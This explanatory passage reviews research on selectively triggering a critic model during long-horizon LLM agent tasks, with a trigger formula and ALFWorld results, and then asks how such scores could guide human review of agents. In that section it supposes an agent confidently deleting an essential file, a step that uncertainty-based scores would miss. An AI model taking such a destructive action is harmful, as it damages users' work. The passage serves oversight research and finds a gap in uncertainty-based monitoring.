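Park, Im and Kwon (2026), in *Selective Critique for Cost-Aware LLM Agents in Long-Horizon Decision Making*, select steps for review while the agent is working. Their agent plays text-based games and chooses from a list of valid actions. A critic, which is the same language model with different instructions, can suggest another action, but consulting it takes time and money. The program consults it when

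entropy / log n + (1 if the top two actions are nearly tied, otherwise 0) > threshold

The second term catches close decisions that entropy misses. If there are 20 valid actions and the agent is split evenly between two, the first term, entropy, is only 0.23. Park and colleagues tested thresholds between 0.30 and 0.45, so entropy alone wouldn't trigger a review, but the second term would because the two actions are tied.

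They justify the rule by approximating the benefit of a review as

chance that the agent is wrong × chance that the critic corrects it × average gain from a correction

The program estimates only the chance of error and treats everything else, including the stakes, as constant. It therefore triggers a review when an agent is undecided between two equally good routes, but not when the agent is sure of a disastrous action. It also assumes that the agent's probabilities are accurate, so an agent that is wrong more often than its probabilities imply gets too few reviews.

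The table shows a 7B model's results on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text. Every version of the agent also retrained on its own successful runs during the test.

| When the critic reviews | Tasks completed | Thousands of tokens per task |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 33.0% | 50 |
| At every step | 62.0% | 282 |
| When entropy is high | 74.6% | 52 |
| When the top two actions are nearly tied | 77.6% | 51 |
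| Both rules combined | 78.3% | 56 |

Reviewing every step was worse than reviewing a few. The critic is no more capable than the agent, so its advice can replace a good action with a bad one, and that risk is worth taking only when the agent is likely to be wrong. The differences between the last three rows are small, and the gap between the last two is just one task out of 134. The main comparisons don't include reviewing the same number of randomly chosen steps, so they don't show how much of the benefit comes from choosing the right steps and how much from limiting how often an unreliable critic interferes.

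### What this means for human review

Three of these scores have proved useful for training, and selective critique has proved useful for review by another model. None of the four experiments tested whether people supervise an agent better when they see its highest-scoring steps.

A score's success in training is weak evidence that it will work for human review. Suppose an agent deletes an essential file every time it reaches a certain step. Its entropy there is close to zero and its action variance is zero, so CARL would rarely return to the step and Chen and colleagues' rule would reject it. That is sensible for methods that learn from differences between the agent's own attempts, but a person could see at once that the agent should leave the file alone. Scores that use alternatives or advice from outside the agent are more likely to find such a step.

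Language-model agents also take longer to review. A person can judge a scene from Pong at a glance, but the CARL-trained 4B reasoning model writes about 800 tokens for each action, and a reviewer may have to read several earlier actions to judge one. A fair experiment would therefore give every group of reviewers the same reading time, select steps by score for some groups and at random for another, and count how many of the agent's serious mistakes each group finds.
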